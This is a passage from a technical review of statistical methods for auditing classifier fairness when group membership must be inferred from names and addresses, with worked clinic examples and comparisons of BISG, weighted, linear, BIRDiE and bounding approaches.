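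Awasthi and colleagues tested the correction on 2,883 English and German footballers. One model used age and a skill rating to predict whether a player earned more than the median wage, and another guessed nationality from the player's name. The assumption was plausible because, among players with the same nationality and actual wage, names should be unrelated to the wage prediction. The true gap was 0.14 on average. Treating the guessed nationalities as true gave an average error of 0.083, which the correction reduced to 0.046 using 250 players of known nationality. With 100 such players, the corrected estimate had an error of 0.054, compared with 0.084 when the gap was measured directly in those 100.

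On the Adult data, where the assumption clearly fails, the correction did better than measuring the gap directly in the small labelled sample, but using the estimated labels without correction did best. For cases where the assumption fails, Awasthi and colleagues propose a formula that also uses the group classifier's error rates among people whom the audited model flags. They estimate these rates by collecting the true group of the people the group classifier is least certain about, which took far fewer labels than random sampling.

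### Correction without any true labels

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, estimate the confusion matrix without knowing anyone's true group. They use three classifiers to estimate each person's group. With two groups, the three labels can combine in eight ways. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the frequencies of these combinations depend on only seven unknowns, namely the size of one group and two error rates for each classifier. The auditor can therefore solve for them if each classifier does better than chance. Zhu and colleagues present weak classifiers as an advantage because a noisy label reveals less about any individual.

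They compared this correction with treating the labels as true. The table gives the average error in the estimated equalized-odds disparity, as a percentage of the true disparity. One version uses the same error rates for everyone, and the other estimates them separately for each prediction of the audited model.

| Data | Accuracy of labels | Labels treated as true | Corrected, same error rates | Corrected, separate error rates |
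|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race (seven classifiers) | 69% | 42–54% | 12–32% | 19–49% |
| Celebrity photos, sex | 82% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Celebrity photos, sex | 65% | 63% | 11% | 19% |
| Celebrity photos, sex | 58% | 79% | 24% | 8% |

The correction helped in almost every case, but neither test used three real, independent sources. For COMPAS, all three group classifiers predicted race from the defendant's name, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. For the photos, Zhu and colleagues used one real group classifier and simulated the other two from it, adding random noise that met the independence condition. The clinic would need something like a surname, an address and a third clue that is related to the other two only through group membership.

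Estimated labels can also mislead someone choosing between models. On COMPAS, they made random forests appear to have smaller disparities than decision trees, when the reverse was true, and made some disparities above 0.10 appear to be 0.02. If label mistakes were unrelated to predictions, every model's TPR gap would shrink by the same factor and the ranking of models would stay the same.

### Missed skew in ad delivery

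An outside auditor of an advertising platform has even less data, because the platform reports only totals. To check whether the platform's algorithm favours one race, auditors run two ads, such as a job ad and a neutral one, to the same audience at the same time and compare the racial make-up of the people who see each. Where voter files do not record race, auditors have to build the audience from estimated labels. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, prove that such an audit understates the racial skew in who sees the ads if the algorithm responds to people's true race.

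One study estimated BISG's error rates on 100,000 North Carolina voters, using a cut-off of 0.5, which Meta uses in its own system for reducing skew. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white, and of those labelled white, 14% were Black. The researchers then used these rates to simulate ads with varying amounts of skew. For an audience of 10,000, which yields about 650 views per ad, an audit using BISG labels missed skews that it would have detected with true race, including one where the algorithm showed a job ad to Black users 20% less often than it should have and to white users 20% more often.

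The finding depends on the assumption about true race. Imana and colleagues defend that assumption by saying that Meta's algorithm uses detailed records of people's behaviour, which they think track race more closely than BISG does. If the algorithm responded to neighbourhood instead, its decisions would be related to BISG's mistakes, and the audit could overstate the skew.

Imana and colleagues use the known label error rates to estimate how many Black and white users saw each ad, and their corrected audit detected the skews that the uncorrected audit had missed. However, they run an ordinary significance test on the corrected numbers without modeling the variance of the label errors. The correction magnifies chance differences between the two ads along with real ones, so the test would probably raise too many false alarms when there is no skew, and some of the extra detections may occur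 only because the test is less strict.

Larger audiences avoid that problem. When the simulated audience grew to 30,000 and then 60,000, the uncorrected audit missed a narrower range of skews. Raising BISG's cut-off to 0.7 also helped, reducing the white share of the people labelled Black from 47% to 38%. But the higher cut-off excludes people whose names and addresses are less distinctive, and the auditor has to search more records to fill the audience.

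## Do group probabilities give a better estimate than estimated labels?

With estimated labels, a patient who has a 56% chance of belonging to the minority counts exactly as much as one with a 99% chance. An auditor can keep the difference by counting the first patient as 0.56 of a minority patient and 0.44 of a majority patient. Chen and colleagues analysed this weighted estimator for approval rates. For a TPR it becomes

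The estimated true positive rate (TPR) of a group is the sum of the group probabilities over flagged people with the condition, divided by the sum of the group probabilities over everyone with the condition.

The same formula gives the FPR among people without the condition. The weighted estimator keeps information that estimated labels omit, but that alone does not make it more accurate.

### Where the weighted estimate goes wrong

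Suppose surnames and addresses sort the clinic's 1,000 patients with diabetes into two sets. In a set of 200, everyone has an 80% chance of belonging to the minority. In the other 800, everyone has a 5% chance. These chances are correct, so the sets contain 160 and 40 minority patients. The model detects 128 patients in the first set and 632 in the second. The weighted estimates are

- minority: (0.80 × 128 + 0.05 × 632) ÷ (0.80 × 200 + 0.05 × 800) = 134 ÷ 200 = 0.67;
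- majority: (0.20 × 128 + 0.95 × 632) ÷ (0.20 × 200 + 0.95 × 800) = 626 ÷ 800 = 0.78.

The estimated gap is −0.11, about half the true gap of −0.20. Labelling the whole first set as minority and the whole second set as majority would give TPRs of 0.64 and 0.79, a gap of −0.15, so the cruder method is more accurate in this example.

The weighted estimator splits each set in proportion to the group shares, so it relies on the independence assumption that Kallus and colleagues consider too unrealistic. The table shows four ways the groups could share the same 128 and 632 detections.

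| | 80% set: minority (of 160) | 80% set: majority (of 40) | 5% set: minority (of 40) | 5% set: majority (of 760) | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proxies matter | 102 | 26 | 32 | 600 | −0.11 |
| Only the group matters (the actual clinic) | 96 | 32 | 24 | 608 | −0.20 |
| Both lower detection | 100 | 28 | 28 | 604 | −0.15 |
| They work in opposite directions | 92 | 36 | 20 | 612 | −0.25 |

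The auditor's file is identical in all four cases, so the weighted estimate is always −0.11. It is right only in the first.

The direction of the weighted estimator's error is often predictable. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that the estimator understates the gap if one of two groups has the higher rate at every combination of surname and place. Estimates based on thresholded labels can either understate or overstate the gap.

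The group probabilities must also be accurate among people with the condition. Probabilities based on census tables, like the census shares of areas, need adjusting when base rates differ between groups.

An auditor can remove the first problem by calculating group probabilities from every input that the classifier uses. Two patients with identical inputs get the same prediction whatever their group, so group gives no further information about the prediction once the inputs are known, and the weighted estimator is sound. McCartan and colleagues make this point about algorithmic decisions in general. But if the clinic's model uses weight and blood pressure, the auditor needs data that link them to race, which the census does not have.

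### How much error in the probabilities can the estimate stand?

An auditor who cannot remove the bias can ask how large it might be. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, express the bias through the average error of the group probabilities in particular cells of the confusion matrix. They work with the miss rate, which is 1 − TPR. For one group,

bias in the miss rate = [M × (1 − m) × e₁ − m × (1 − M) × e₂] ÷ s,

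where

- M is the miss rate for everyone and m is the weighted miss rate for the group;
- e₁ is the average error (probability minus truth) among people whom the model missed;
- e₂ is the average error among people whom the model detected;
- s is the group's true share of people with the condition.

In the clinic, the probabilities for the 240 missed patients add up to 66 minority patients, but the true number is 80, so e₁ is −0.058. The probabilities for the 760 detected patients add up to 134, but the true number is 120, so e₂ is +0.018. With M = 0.24, m = 0.33 and s = 0.20, the bias is −0.07, which is the estimated miss rate of 0.33 minus the true rate of 0.40. The same calculation applies to the FPR, with false alarms in place of missed patients and correctly unflagged people in place of detected patients.

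The auditor can calculate M and m, and may find s in published figures on how common the disease is in each group. The errors e₁ and e₂ depend on people's true groups, which are not recorded, so Wastvedt and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis. The auditor chooses a plausible range for each error and calculates the resulting range of bias. The lowest e₁ with the highest e₂ gives one end of that range, and the reverse gives the other. Repeating the calculation on resampled data accounts for sampling error.

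If the clinic's auditor assumes errors of at most three percentage points, the minority's TPR is between 0.61 and 0.73 and the majority's is between 0.77 and 0.80. The gap is then between −0.19 and −0.04. This range correctly shows that the minority's TPR is lower, but it narrowly excludes the true gap because the error among missed patients is almost six points, not three. Wastvedt and colleagues also make a sign error in the correction. They define the bias as estimate minus truth but add it to the estimate, when it should be subtracted. This doesn't change the bounds when the assumed errors are symmetric around zero.

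In their simulations, a range of plus or minus three points contained the bias even when group membership strongly affected the outcome after accounting for the proxies. Both simulated groups were close to half the population, so three points was a relative error of only 6%. With samples of 1,000 to 10,000, sampling error usually mattered more than bias. Less accurate probabilities required wider ranges, which is a problem for small groups. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a random member of a group gets a higher probability of belonging to it than a random non-member. For BISG, this chance is 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest US groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

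Wastvedt and colleagues also give a bound that does not require guessing the two errors:

size of the bias ≤ (1 + m) × |1 − (average group probability ÷ s)|,

where the average is over people with the condition. The bound rests on an assumption that the total error among missed people is no larger than the total error among everyone with the condition. This holds if the probabilities are too high, or too low, for missed and detected people alike.

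The assumption fails in the clinic. The probabilities average 0.20, exactly the minority's share, so the bound is zero while the true bias is 0.07. Whenever the probabilities are right on average among people with the condition, the errors for missed and detected people cancel, and making the assumption is the same as supposing there is no bias. The assumption held in nearly all the simulations, probably because group usually affected the outcome there, which made the probabilities err in the same direction for missed and detected people. An auditor with well-calibrated probabilities should prefer the sensitivity analysis.

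### Osteoporosis screening among Medicare patients

Wastvedt and colleagues applied the sensitivity analysis to a version of SCORE, a tool that selects women for bone scans. They used claims from women enrolled in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, between July 2016 and December 2017. Their model used a woman's age, weight category, number of fracture claims, oestrogen use and rheumatoid arthritis to predict whether she would be diagnosed with osteoporosis within six months of a fracture. They estimated the FPR and miss rate on 100,000 women, using probabilities from BISG and from a version of BISG that also uses first names.

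They tried five levels of error. Two came from the difference between the average probabilities and the true group shares in health-insurance marketplace data. The other three were assumed relative errors of 5%, 10% and 20%. At 20%, a group making up 10% of patients might have an average probability of 8% or 12%. Because the formula needs each group's share of women with osteoporosis, they dropped Asian American and Pacific Islander women and multiracial women, for whom they found no reliable prevalence figures.

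The answer depended on whether the errors in the probabilities were related to the model's mistakes. If they were unrelated, the FPRs of some of the four remaining groups differed even at high levels of error. If they were perfectly related, the ranges for all four groups overlapped at the 20% level. At the error level of the version with first names, the bias was small either way. When Wastvedt and colleagues combined the error rates into one measure of the tool's usefulness, Black and Hispanic women scored highest, mainly because of a low miss rate for Black women and a low FPR for Hispanic women.

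They consider it safe to assume unrelated errors, since they see no link between osteoporosis and having an uncommon name for one's race or living among people of another race. That seems optimistic, because the outcome is a recorded diagnosis, which depends on getting a scan, and access to scans may vary by neighbourhood. The error levels also come from averages over whole populations, which can hide bias. The clinic's probabilities have an average error of zero but still produce a biased TPR.

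### Bracketing the gap with two estimates

The linear estimator can provide a helpful second estimate from the same probabilities. It is the slope from regressing detection on group probability among people with the condition. In the clinic, the detection rate falls from 0.79 to 0.64 as the minority probability rises from 0.05 to 0.80, so the slope is −0.15 ÷ 0.75 = −0.20. The method is ecological regression with people in place of areas, and it relies on a similar assumption, that detection is unrelated to the probability within each true group.

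The two estimates have a fixed relationship:

weighted estimate = linear estimate × (variance of the probabilities ÷ [p × (1 − p)]),

where p is the average probability. In the clinic, the ratio is 0.09 ÷ 0.16 = 0.56. The ratio cannot exceed 1, so the weighted estimate is always the closer of the two to zero. Elzayn and colleagues derived how far the weighted estimate is from the truth in their study of voter turnout:

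weighted estimate = true gap − (average covariance of detection and group, among people with the same probability) ÷ (variance of group membership).

The linear estimate has the same kind of bias as the regression across areas, and its bias depends on the covariance of detection and probability among people in the same group. As with contextual reinforcement, the true gap lies between the two estimates if both covariances have the same sign. They do in the third row of the table above, where minority patients do worse than majority patients with the same proxies, and patients in the 80% set do worse than members of their own group in the 5% set. The true gap of −0.15 lies between the estimates of −0.20 and −0.11. In the fourth row, minority patients still do worse than majority patients with the same proxies, but patients in the 80% set do better than members of their own group in the 5%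 set. The covariances therefore have opposite signs, and the true gap of −0.25 lies outside the range of the two estimates.

The two covariances involve true group membership, so Elzayn and colleagues calculate their signs in a small sample where it is known. For the first covariance, they sort people into bins of similar probability and check within each bin whether one group has the higher rate. For the second, they check within each true group whether the rate rises or falls with the probability. They then compute both estimates on the full dataset.

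In the six-state voter test, this method gave ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues. The ranges contained the true gap once Elzayn and colleagues allowed for sampling error. Results for random forests were similar to those for logistic regression. The method worked even though the voters' group probabilities were not perfectly calibrated. Where calibration is worse, Elzayn and colleagues suggest regressing true group on the probability in the labelled sample and using the fitted values in place of the original probabilities.

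The first covariance would be harder to estimate for the clinic's auditor than for turnout, which is a common outcome. A random sample of 500 would include only about ten minority patients with diabetes, so the estimate would have the wrong sign about one time in five. The auditor could reduce that risk by asking only patients with diabetes about their race.

### Treating surnames as a source of variation

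McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), needs no labelled sample. The weighted estimator requires that, among people named Smith in the same place, Black and white people have the same outcomes on average. BIRDiE instead requires that, among white people in the same place, those named Smith and those named Thomas have the same outcomes on average. More generally, it requires surname to be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, place and any other recorded characteristics.

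Race may then affect the outcome directly, which is what an audit is looking for. Suppose the two sets in the clinic example are two sets of surnames in one neighbourhood. Each gives an equation:

- 0.64 = 0.80 × TPR(minority) + 0.20 × TPR(majority)
- 0.79 = 0.05 × TPR(minority) + 0.95 × TPR(majority)

Solving the equations gives 0.60 and 0.80, the true rates. Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a few groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. The method compares surnames within the same place, so a better hospital in a minority neighbourhood does not distort the comparison, though it does distort a regression across areas.

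Solving the equations by least squares can produce rates below 0 or above 1, and is erratic in places with few people. BIRDiE instead fits a statistical model that keeps rates between 0 and 1 and can share information between places. One way to fit it is to alternate between estimating each group's rate, using the current probabilities as weights, and updating each person's probability in light of the outcome. At the clinic's final rates, a patient in the 80% set whom the clinic's model missed has an 89% chance of belonging to the minority, and one whom it detected has a 75% chance. Weighting by these updated probabilities gives the true gap.

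McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's October 2022 voter file, with party registration as the outcome. They hid race, calculated BISG probabilities and compared four estimates of the Black-white gap in Democratic registration.

| Method | Estimated gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| True gap | 54.6 |
| Weighted by BISG probabilities | 16.8 |
| Most likely race as label | 26.5 |
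| BIRDiE, separate model for each county | 48.9 |
| BIRDiE, model sharing information between counties | 48.8 |

BIRDiE reduced the error by up to 84% compared with the weighted estimator. Estimated labels also did better than the weighted estimator, as in the clinic example. Party registration suits BIRDiE well because race has a very strong effect on it that name and place do not capture. Where the direct effect of race is small, the weighted estimator has less error for BIRDiE to remove.

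The surname assumption can fail if surnames are related to outcomes within a racial group. For example, people of Indian and Vietnamese descent share a census category but not surnames, and their outcomes may differ. McCartan and colleagues sorted surnames into nine groups by likely origin, using records from the 1930 census and a list of Asian surnames. Party registration was related to these groups even after they controlled for race and county, but the correlations were mostly around 0.01. Adding the surname groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by one percentage point on average and 3.6 points at most. The assumption also fails if the decision-maker uses the name itself.

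They then used BIRDiE on 17 million US tax returns for 2019, which don't record race. They estimated that 10.6% of white filers and 6.5% of Black filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction. The true rates are unknown, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from the voter file.

A TPR needs one more step, because it is a rate among people with the condition, and BISG probabilities ignore the condition. McCartan and colleagues describe two ways to estimate a rate given a further variable:

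- Combine the condition and the flag into one outcome with four values (ill and flagged, ill and not flagged, healthy and flagged, healthy and not flagged) and estimate the share of each group with each value. The TPR is the first share divided by the sum of the first two, and the FPR is the third divided by the sum of the last two.
- Estimate how common the condition is in each group, update everyone's group probability accordingly, and then run BIRDiE again on the flags with the updated probabilities.

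Both versions correct for unequal base rates, which the plain weighted estimator does not, but they need a stronger assumption, that surname is unrelated both to having the condition and to being flagged given the condition. For diabetes, differences in health between Asian subgroups make the first part doubtful. McCartan and colleagues suggest that such estimates could be used to measure algorithmic fairness, but they tested them on voters, not on a classifier's error rates.

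### Estimating the group's share instead of each person's group

To compute a TPR, an auditor does not need to know anything about individuals. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, rewrite it as

TPR of a group = overall TPR × (group's share of detected people ÷ group's share of everyone with the condition).

For the clinic's minority this is 0.76 × (0.158 ÷ 0.20) = 0.60. Only the two shares have to be estimated, which is the purpose of quantification, a branch of machine learning that predicts how common a class is in a set of people. Its two simplest methods are counting estimated labels and averaging group probabilities. Fabris and colleagues prove that the first corresponds to the thresholded estimator and the second to the weighted one.

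Group probabilities and estimated labels both give wrong estimates when the group shares in the new population differ from those in the data behind the probabilities. Suppose a labelled sample is half minority, and a clue such as a surname type points to the right group 80% of the time. People with the minority clue get a 0.80 probability of being in the minority, and everyone else gets 0.20. If the new population is only 20% minority, 32% of it has the minority clue, and the average probability is 39%. The SLD method, named after its inventors' initials, corrects this in rounds. It takes 39% as the new share, adjusts every probability to fit, and averages again, which gives 32%, then 28%, and eventually 20%. Other methods correct the count using the group classifier's known error rates, as the confusion-matrix correction does for labels.

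These corrections assume that only the group shares change, while members of each group look the same in both populations. Fabris and colleagues train one quantifier on labelled people the audited classifier flags and another on those it does not, to allow for mistakes that depend on the classifier's prediction.

They tested the methods on Adult, COMPAS and the records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. From each dataset they took a training set for the classifier, a labelled set for the quantifiers and a test set. In some experiments they changed the group shares among flagged or unflagged people, either in the test set or in the labelled set. In another they kept the shares the same and reduced the labelled set to as few as 1,000 people. The table gives the average error in the estimated gap in flag rates. The last column gives the error from assuming that the group shares among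 flagged and unflagged people match those in the labelled set.

| Experiment | Data | Labels | Weighted | SLD | Shares copied from labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares change in test set | Adult, sex | 0.382 | 0.299 | 0.055 | 0.397 |
| | COMPAS, race | 0.541 | 0.337 | 0.169 | 0.349 |
| | Credit cards, sex | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.190 | 0.334 |
| Shares change in labelled set | Adult, sex | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.081 | 0.295 |
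| | COMPAS, race | 0.498 | 0.264 | 0.160 | 0.275 |
| | Credit cards, sex | 0.429 | 0.204 | 0.171 | 0.210 |
| Smaller labelled set, no change | Adult, sex | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| | COMPAS, race | 0.353 | 0.030 | 0.135 | 0.029 |
| | Credit cards, sex | 0.177 | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.016 |

The weighted estimator was more accurate than estimated labels in all nine rows, the opposite of the result for party registration. One reason is that Fabris and colleagues calculate the probabilities from the same inputs that the audited classifier uses, and once those inputs are known, group membership gives no further information about the prediction. When nothing shifted, the weighted estimator was very accurate, but so was copying the shares from the labelled set, so the probabilities added nothing.

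SLD was the most accurate of the four whenever the shares changed. The changes were severe, moving the true gap in Adult from about 0.3 to anywhere between −0.7 and +0.9, so these tests are more useful for finding which methods fail than for predicting how large errors would be in a typical audit. When the test set changed, even SLD was off by more than 0.1 in about 60% of the COMPAS estimates. When nothing changed, it did worse than the weighted estimator, so an auditor choosing between them has to judge how much the labelled people differ from everyone else.

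Fabris and colleagues prove that their approach covers the TPR gap, but they tested it only on the gap in flag rates to avoid the problem of unknown outcomes. A bank, for example, never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Estimating a TPR would also need more labelled data. Of 500 randomly chosen clinic patients, the model would have missed about 12 with diabetes, far too few to train a quantifier for that set. The method has a privacy advantage, because Fabris and colleagues identified two quantifiers that estimated the gap accurately but were poor at guessing any individual's group.

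### Weighted estimates in use at LinkedIn

Privacy constraints shaped the system LinkedIn uses to check its ranking algorithms for racial disparities. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that about 6% of its US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. Because these members chose to answer, they may not represent the rest, and LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected estimates had the right sign, but their size was hard to estimate accurately, and every new AI system would have needed its own correction.

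It settled on the weighted estimator, using BISG probabilities combined with the survey answers. The calculation involves two teams that never see each other's data. The responsible-AI team holds the demographic information, and a product team holds the algorithm's scores and outcomes. A measurement proceeds as follows:

1. The responsible-AI team randomly changes some survey answers, so that nobody can be sure of any member's true answer. It then combines them with BISG probabilities and limits any probability that is close to certainty.
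2. Both teams encrypt the member identifiers, each with its own key. The result is the same in either order, so they can match members without revealing who they are.
3. The product team sends its test values in a form of encryption that allows addition and multiplication by known numbers. The responsible-AI team multiplies each value by the group probability and adds them up without decrypting anything.
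4. The product team decrypts only the totals. Both teams then delete the data on individual members.

The weighted estimator suits this encryption because it needs only two sums and a division, and the division can happen after decryption. A 2024 LinkedIn report introduced the design and tested the estimators on unencrypted data. The 2026 system runs the whole procedure encrypted, and LinkedIn has used it on two ranking systems. The 2026 system measures disparities in ranking for the people being ranked and the people viewing the results, not the TPR and FPR of a classifier.

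Encryption does not reduce the bias of the weighted estimator, and Osoba and colleagues list biased disparity estimates among BISG's known limitations. The linear estimator would work under the same encryption, because it also multiplies the test values by numbers that the responsible-AI team already knows and adds them up. LinkedIn could then report both estimates, but it would still have to rely on survey answers from the 6% of members who chose to respond to decide whether the true gap lies between them.

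## How large could the true gap be, given how often the estimated labels are wrong?

Every estimate from group probabilities assumes something about how detection relates to group and proxies, and many auditors have no labelled patients with whom to check that assumption. They may still know how often their group classifier is wrong, because its developer tested it on people who had stated their group. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) shows how to combine those error rates with the gap measured on estimated labels to calculate a limit on the true gap, which holds regardless of which people are mislabelled.

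### The worst 40 people to mislabel

Suppose a new group classifier labels the clinic's 10,000 patients. It labels 200 of the patients with diabetes as minority and 800 as majority. The diabetes model detects 120 of the 200 and 640 of the 800, so the measured TPRs are 0.60 and 0.80. The developer reports that, in every 10,000 people, the group classifier wrongly labels 20 as minority and 20 as majority, which makes it 99.6% accurate.

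The auditor doesn't know whether any of the 40 mislabelled patients has diabetes. The gap is largest if all of them do, and if

- the 20 wrongly labelled as minority are majority patients whom the model detected;
- the 20 wrongly labelled as majority are minority patients whom the model missed.

| Patients with diabetes | Detected | Missed | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled minority | 120 | 80 | 0.60 |
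| Labelled majority | 640 | 160 | 0.80 |
| True minority, worst case | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| True majority, worst case | 660 | 140 | 0.825 |

The true gap is then −0.325. In the opposite arrangement, the model missed the 20 majority patients and detected the 20 minority ones. The TPR is 0.70 for the minority and 0.775 for the majority, so the gap is −0.075. The auditor can conclude that the model detects diabetes less often in the minority, but the difference could be as small as 7.5 percentage points or as large as 32.5.

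Both extremes are unlikely. If the labelling mistakes had nothing to do with diabetes or detection, only about four of the 40 mislabelled patients would have diabetes, and the true gap would be about −0.203. The range is wide because the developer's data don't record diabetes, so all the mistakes could fall on the tenth of patients who have it. If the developer could show that only two patients with diabetes were mislabelled in each direction, the range would shrink to between −0.21 and −0.19.

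### The general formula

Bharti and colleagues assume two datasets with the same features. One also records group, and the developer uses it to train and test the group classifier. The other records the true outcome, and the auditor adds estimated labels and the audited model's predictions to it. For the TPR gap, the auditor needs:

- U₁, the share of all people whom the group classifier wrongly labels as minority, and U₀, the share whom it wrongly labels as majority;
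- ΔU = U₀ − U₁;
- r̂₁, the share of all people who have the condition and the label "minority", and r̂₀, the same for "majority";
- α̂₁ and α̂₀, the TPRs measured in the two labelled groups.

Theorem 1 then gives

|true TPR gap| ≤ max{ |B + C₀|, |B − C₁| },

where

- B = α̂₁ × r̂₁ ÷ (r̂₁ + ΔU) − α̂₀ × r̂₀ ÷ (r̂₀ − ΔU);
- C₀ = U₀ × [1 ÷ (r̂₁ + ΔU) + 1 ÷ (r̂₀ − ΔU)];
- C₁ = U₁ × [the same bracket].

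The term r̂₁ + ΔU is the share of people who would truly be in the minority and have the condition if every wrong label belonged to someone with the condition. For the clinic, U₁ and U₀ are both 0.002, so ΔU is zero and B equals the measured gap of −0.20. With r̂₁ = 0.02 and r̂₀ = 0.08, C₀ and C₁ are both 0.002 × (50 + 12.5) = 0.125, so the limit is 0.20 + 0.125 = 0.325.

The theorem gives only the larger absolute value, but its proof also shows that the true gap lies between B − C₁ and B + C₀. This range is more useful to an auditor because it can show which group is worse off. The proof applies the Fréchet inequalities to two cells, people labelled minority and people labelled majority, whereas Kallus and colleagues use a cell for every combination of proxies.

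The range also depends on the direction of the mistakes. It would be −0.31 to −0.01 if all 40 were majority patients labelled as minority, and −0.34 to −0.12 if all 40 were minority patients labelled as majority.

The same formula bounds the FPR gap, using people without the condition instead of those with it. If the measured FPRs are 0.15 among 1,800 healthy patients labelled minority and 0.10 among 7,200 labelled majority, the FPR gap lies between +0.036 and +0.064. The same 40 mistakes matter much less here because nine times as many patients are healthy as have diabetes. The worst cases for the two gaps can't both occur, since the 40 patients would have to have diabetes for one and be healthy for the other.

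Bharti and colleagues prove that the limit is tight, meaning that some population with these error rates and measured TPRs would have a true gap that large. They concede that such populations are unlikely.

### How accurate must the labels be?

The theorem requires a condition, Assumption 1, in each labelled group:

U₁ ÷ r̂₁ ≤ α̂₁ ≤ 1 − U₁ ÷ r̂₁, and the same with 0 in place of 1.

Among the people with the condition in each labelled group, the model must have detected at least as many as there are wrong labels, and missed at least as many. Otherwise the worst case would require more detected or missed people than exist. In the clinic, the smallest of the four detected and missed counts is the 80 missed patients labelled minority, well above the 20 wrong labels. An auditor can always check this requirement, which is an advantage over the assumption that label mistakes are unrelated to predictions.

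The group classifier from the earlier examples, which is right for 80% of each group, makes too many errors for the formula to apply. It labels 1,600 majority patients as minority, but only 320 patients with that label have diabetes, so the formula's term r̂₁ + ΔU would correspond to −880 people. An auditor could still apply the Fréchet inequalities directly, but they would only limit the TPR gap to between −1 and +0.64.

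The rarer a disease is, the more accurate the group labels must be. The number of wrong labels in each labelled group, counting people with and without the disease, can't exceed half the number of people in that group who have the disease. The group classifier's overall error rate therefore can't exceed half the base rate. For a disease that affects 10% of people, the labels must be at least 95% accurate, and for one that affects 1%, at least 99.5%. The actual requirement is usually stricter. At the clinic's measured TPRs, it allows at most 80 wrong labels in the minority and 160 in the majority, so the labels must be at least 97.6% accurate.

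A good diabetes model is also harder to audit. If it detected 190 of the 200 patients labelled minority, it would miss only ten, fewer than the 20 wrong labels, so the condition would fail.

To bound both halves of the equalized-odds gap, Bharti and colleagues assume that the detected, missed, falsely flagged and correctly unflagged people in each labelled group each number at least as many as the group's wrong labels. At most a quarter of the labels in a group can therefore be wrong, whatever the base rate. They call this assumption relatively mild, which seems optimistic for race. In the North Carolina data of Xin and colleagues, 26% of the 379,681 voters labelled Black had reported something else.

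### X-rays, footballers and health insurance

Bharti and colleagues tested the method on three real datasets that record the group, so that they could compare the bound with the truth:

- CheXpert holds 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients. The audited model predicts whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the group classifier guesses the patient's sex from the image.
- The footballer test repeats the one by Awasthi and colleagues, with a model that predicts above-median wages and nationalities guessed from names, but for other pairs of nationalities.
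- For Californians with low incomes, the model predicts from 2018 census data whether they have public health insurance. The group classifier guesses their sex from the other census answers.

The paper shows its bounds and the true gaps only in charts. The largest possible gaps in this table come from putting the paper's published, rounded rates into Theorem 1, so they are approximate.

| Data and groups | Wrong labels | Measured TPR gap | Largest possible TPR gap | Measured FPR gap | Largest possible FPR gap |
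|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, sex | 2.3% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Footballers, English and Argentine | 3.3% | 0.26 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| Footballers, French and Spanish | 5.3% | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Health insurance, sex | 7% | 0.06 | 0.5 | not given | condition fails |

The X-ray result for the TPR is the most reassuring. Bharti and colleagues resampled the test set 1,000 times and put the limit on the TPR gap at about 0.10. A hospital could use that to rule out a large difference between men and women in how often the model catches an abnormality. The limit on the FPR gap is several times larger because only about 15% of the X-rays show nothing abnormal.

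For the English and Argentine players, the TPR gap must be at least 0.16, so the wage model correctly classifies well-paid Argentine players more often than well-paid English ones. (The paper's two error rates for these players, 0.8% and 1.5%, don't add up to its total of 3.3%, but the result barely changes if the second rate should be 2.5%.) The other TPR ranges include zero. With 7% of labels wrong, the insurance model's true gap could be eight times the measured one.

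The insurance model fails the condition for the FPR because it produces very few false positives. The French and Spanish players barely meet the condition. None of these outcomes is rare, and the condition would probably have failed more often in a test on a rare outcome.

Bharti and colleagues also simulated data in which the outcome is less predictable in one group. They generated 1,000 classifiers with random weights and used a group classifier that was wrong for 4% of people. When its mistakes were evenly split, even classifiers adjusted to minimize the limit on the true gap could still have had a gap of up to about 0.15. With estimated labels, a model can be shown to be fair only to within a certain precision. In the clinic example, a model with no measured gap could have a true TPR gap of up to 0.125.

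### If the error rates don't carry over

The auditor can check Assumption 1, but not whether U₁ and U₀ are right for the people in the audit. Bharti and colleagues assume that both datasets come from the same population, and list this as a limitation. If the group classifier wrongly put 40 of the clinic's patients in each group instead of 20, the true gap could be anywhere from −0.45 to +0.05. An auditor relying on the developer's figures would then report a limit that is too low and a definite direction for the gap, when it could go either way.

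Error rates for a whole state may not apply to a clinic that serves one part of a city. Xin and colleagues found that errors in labels estimated from names and addresses varied with the racial make-up, income and poverty of the ZIP code.

U₁ and U₀ also depend on group sizes, even if the group classifier is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose it mislabels 1% of each group. In a population that is 20% minority, U₁ is 0.8% and U₀ is 0.2%, but in one that is half minority, both are 0.5%. An auditor should ask the developer for the error rate within each true group and recalculate U₁ and U₀ for the local population, if its make-up is known.

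A label error rate as low as 40 in 10,000 is hard to measure. A test on 500 people has about a one-in-seven chance of finding no mistakes, which would lead the auditor to treat the labels as perfect. The developer needs a test set of many thousands, and the auditor should use the upper end of the margin of error for the measured error rate.

### Extending the bound to risk scores

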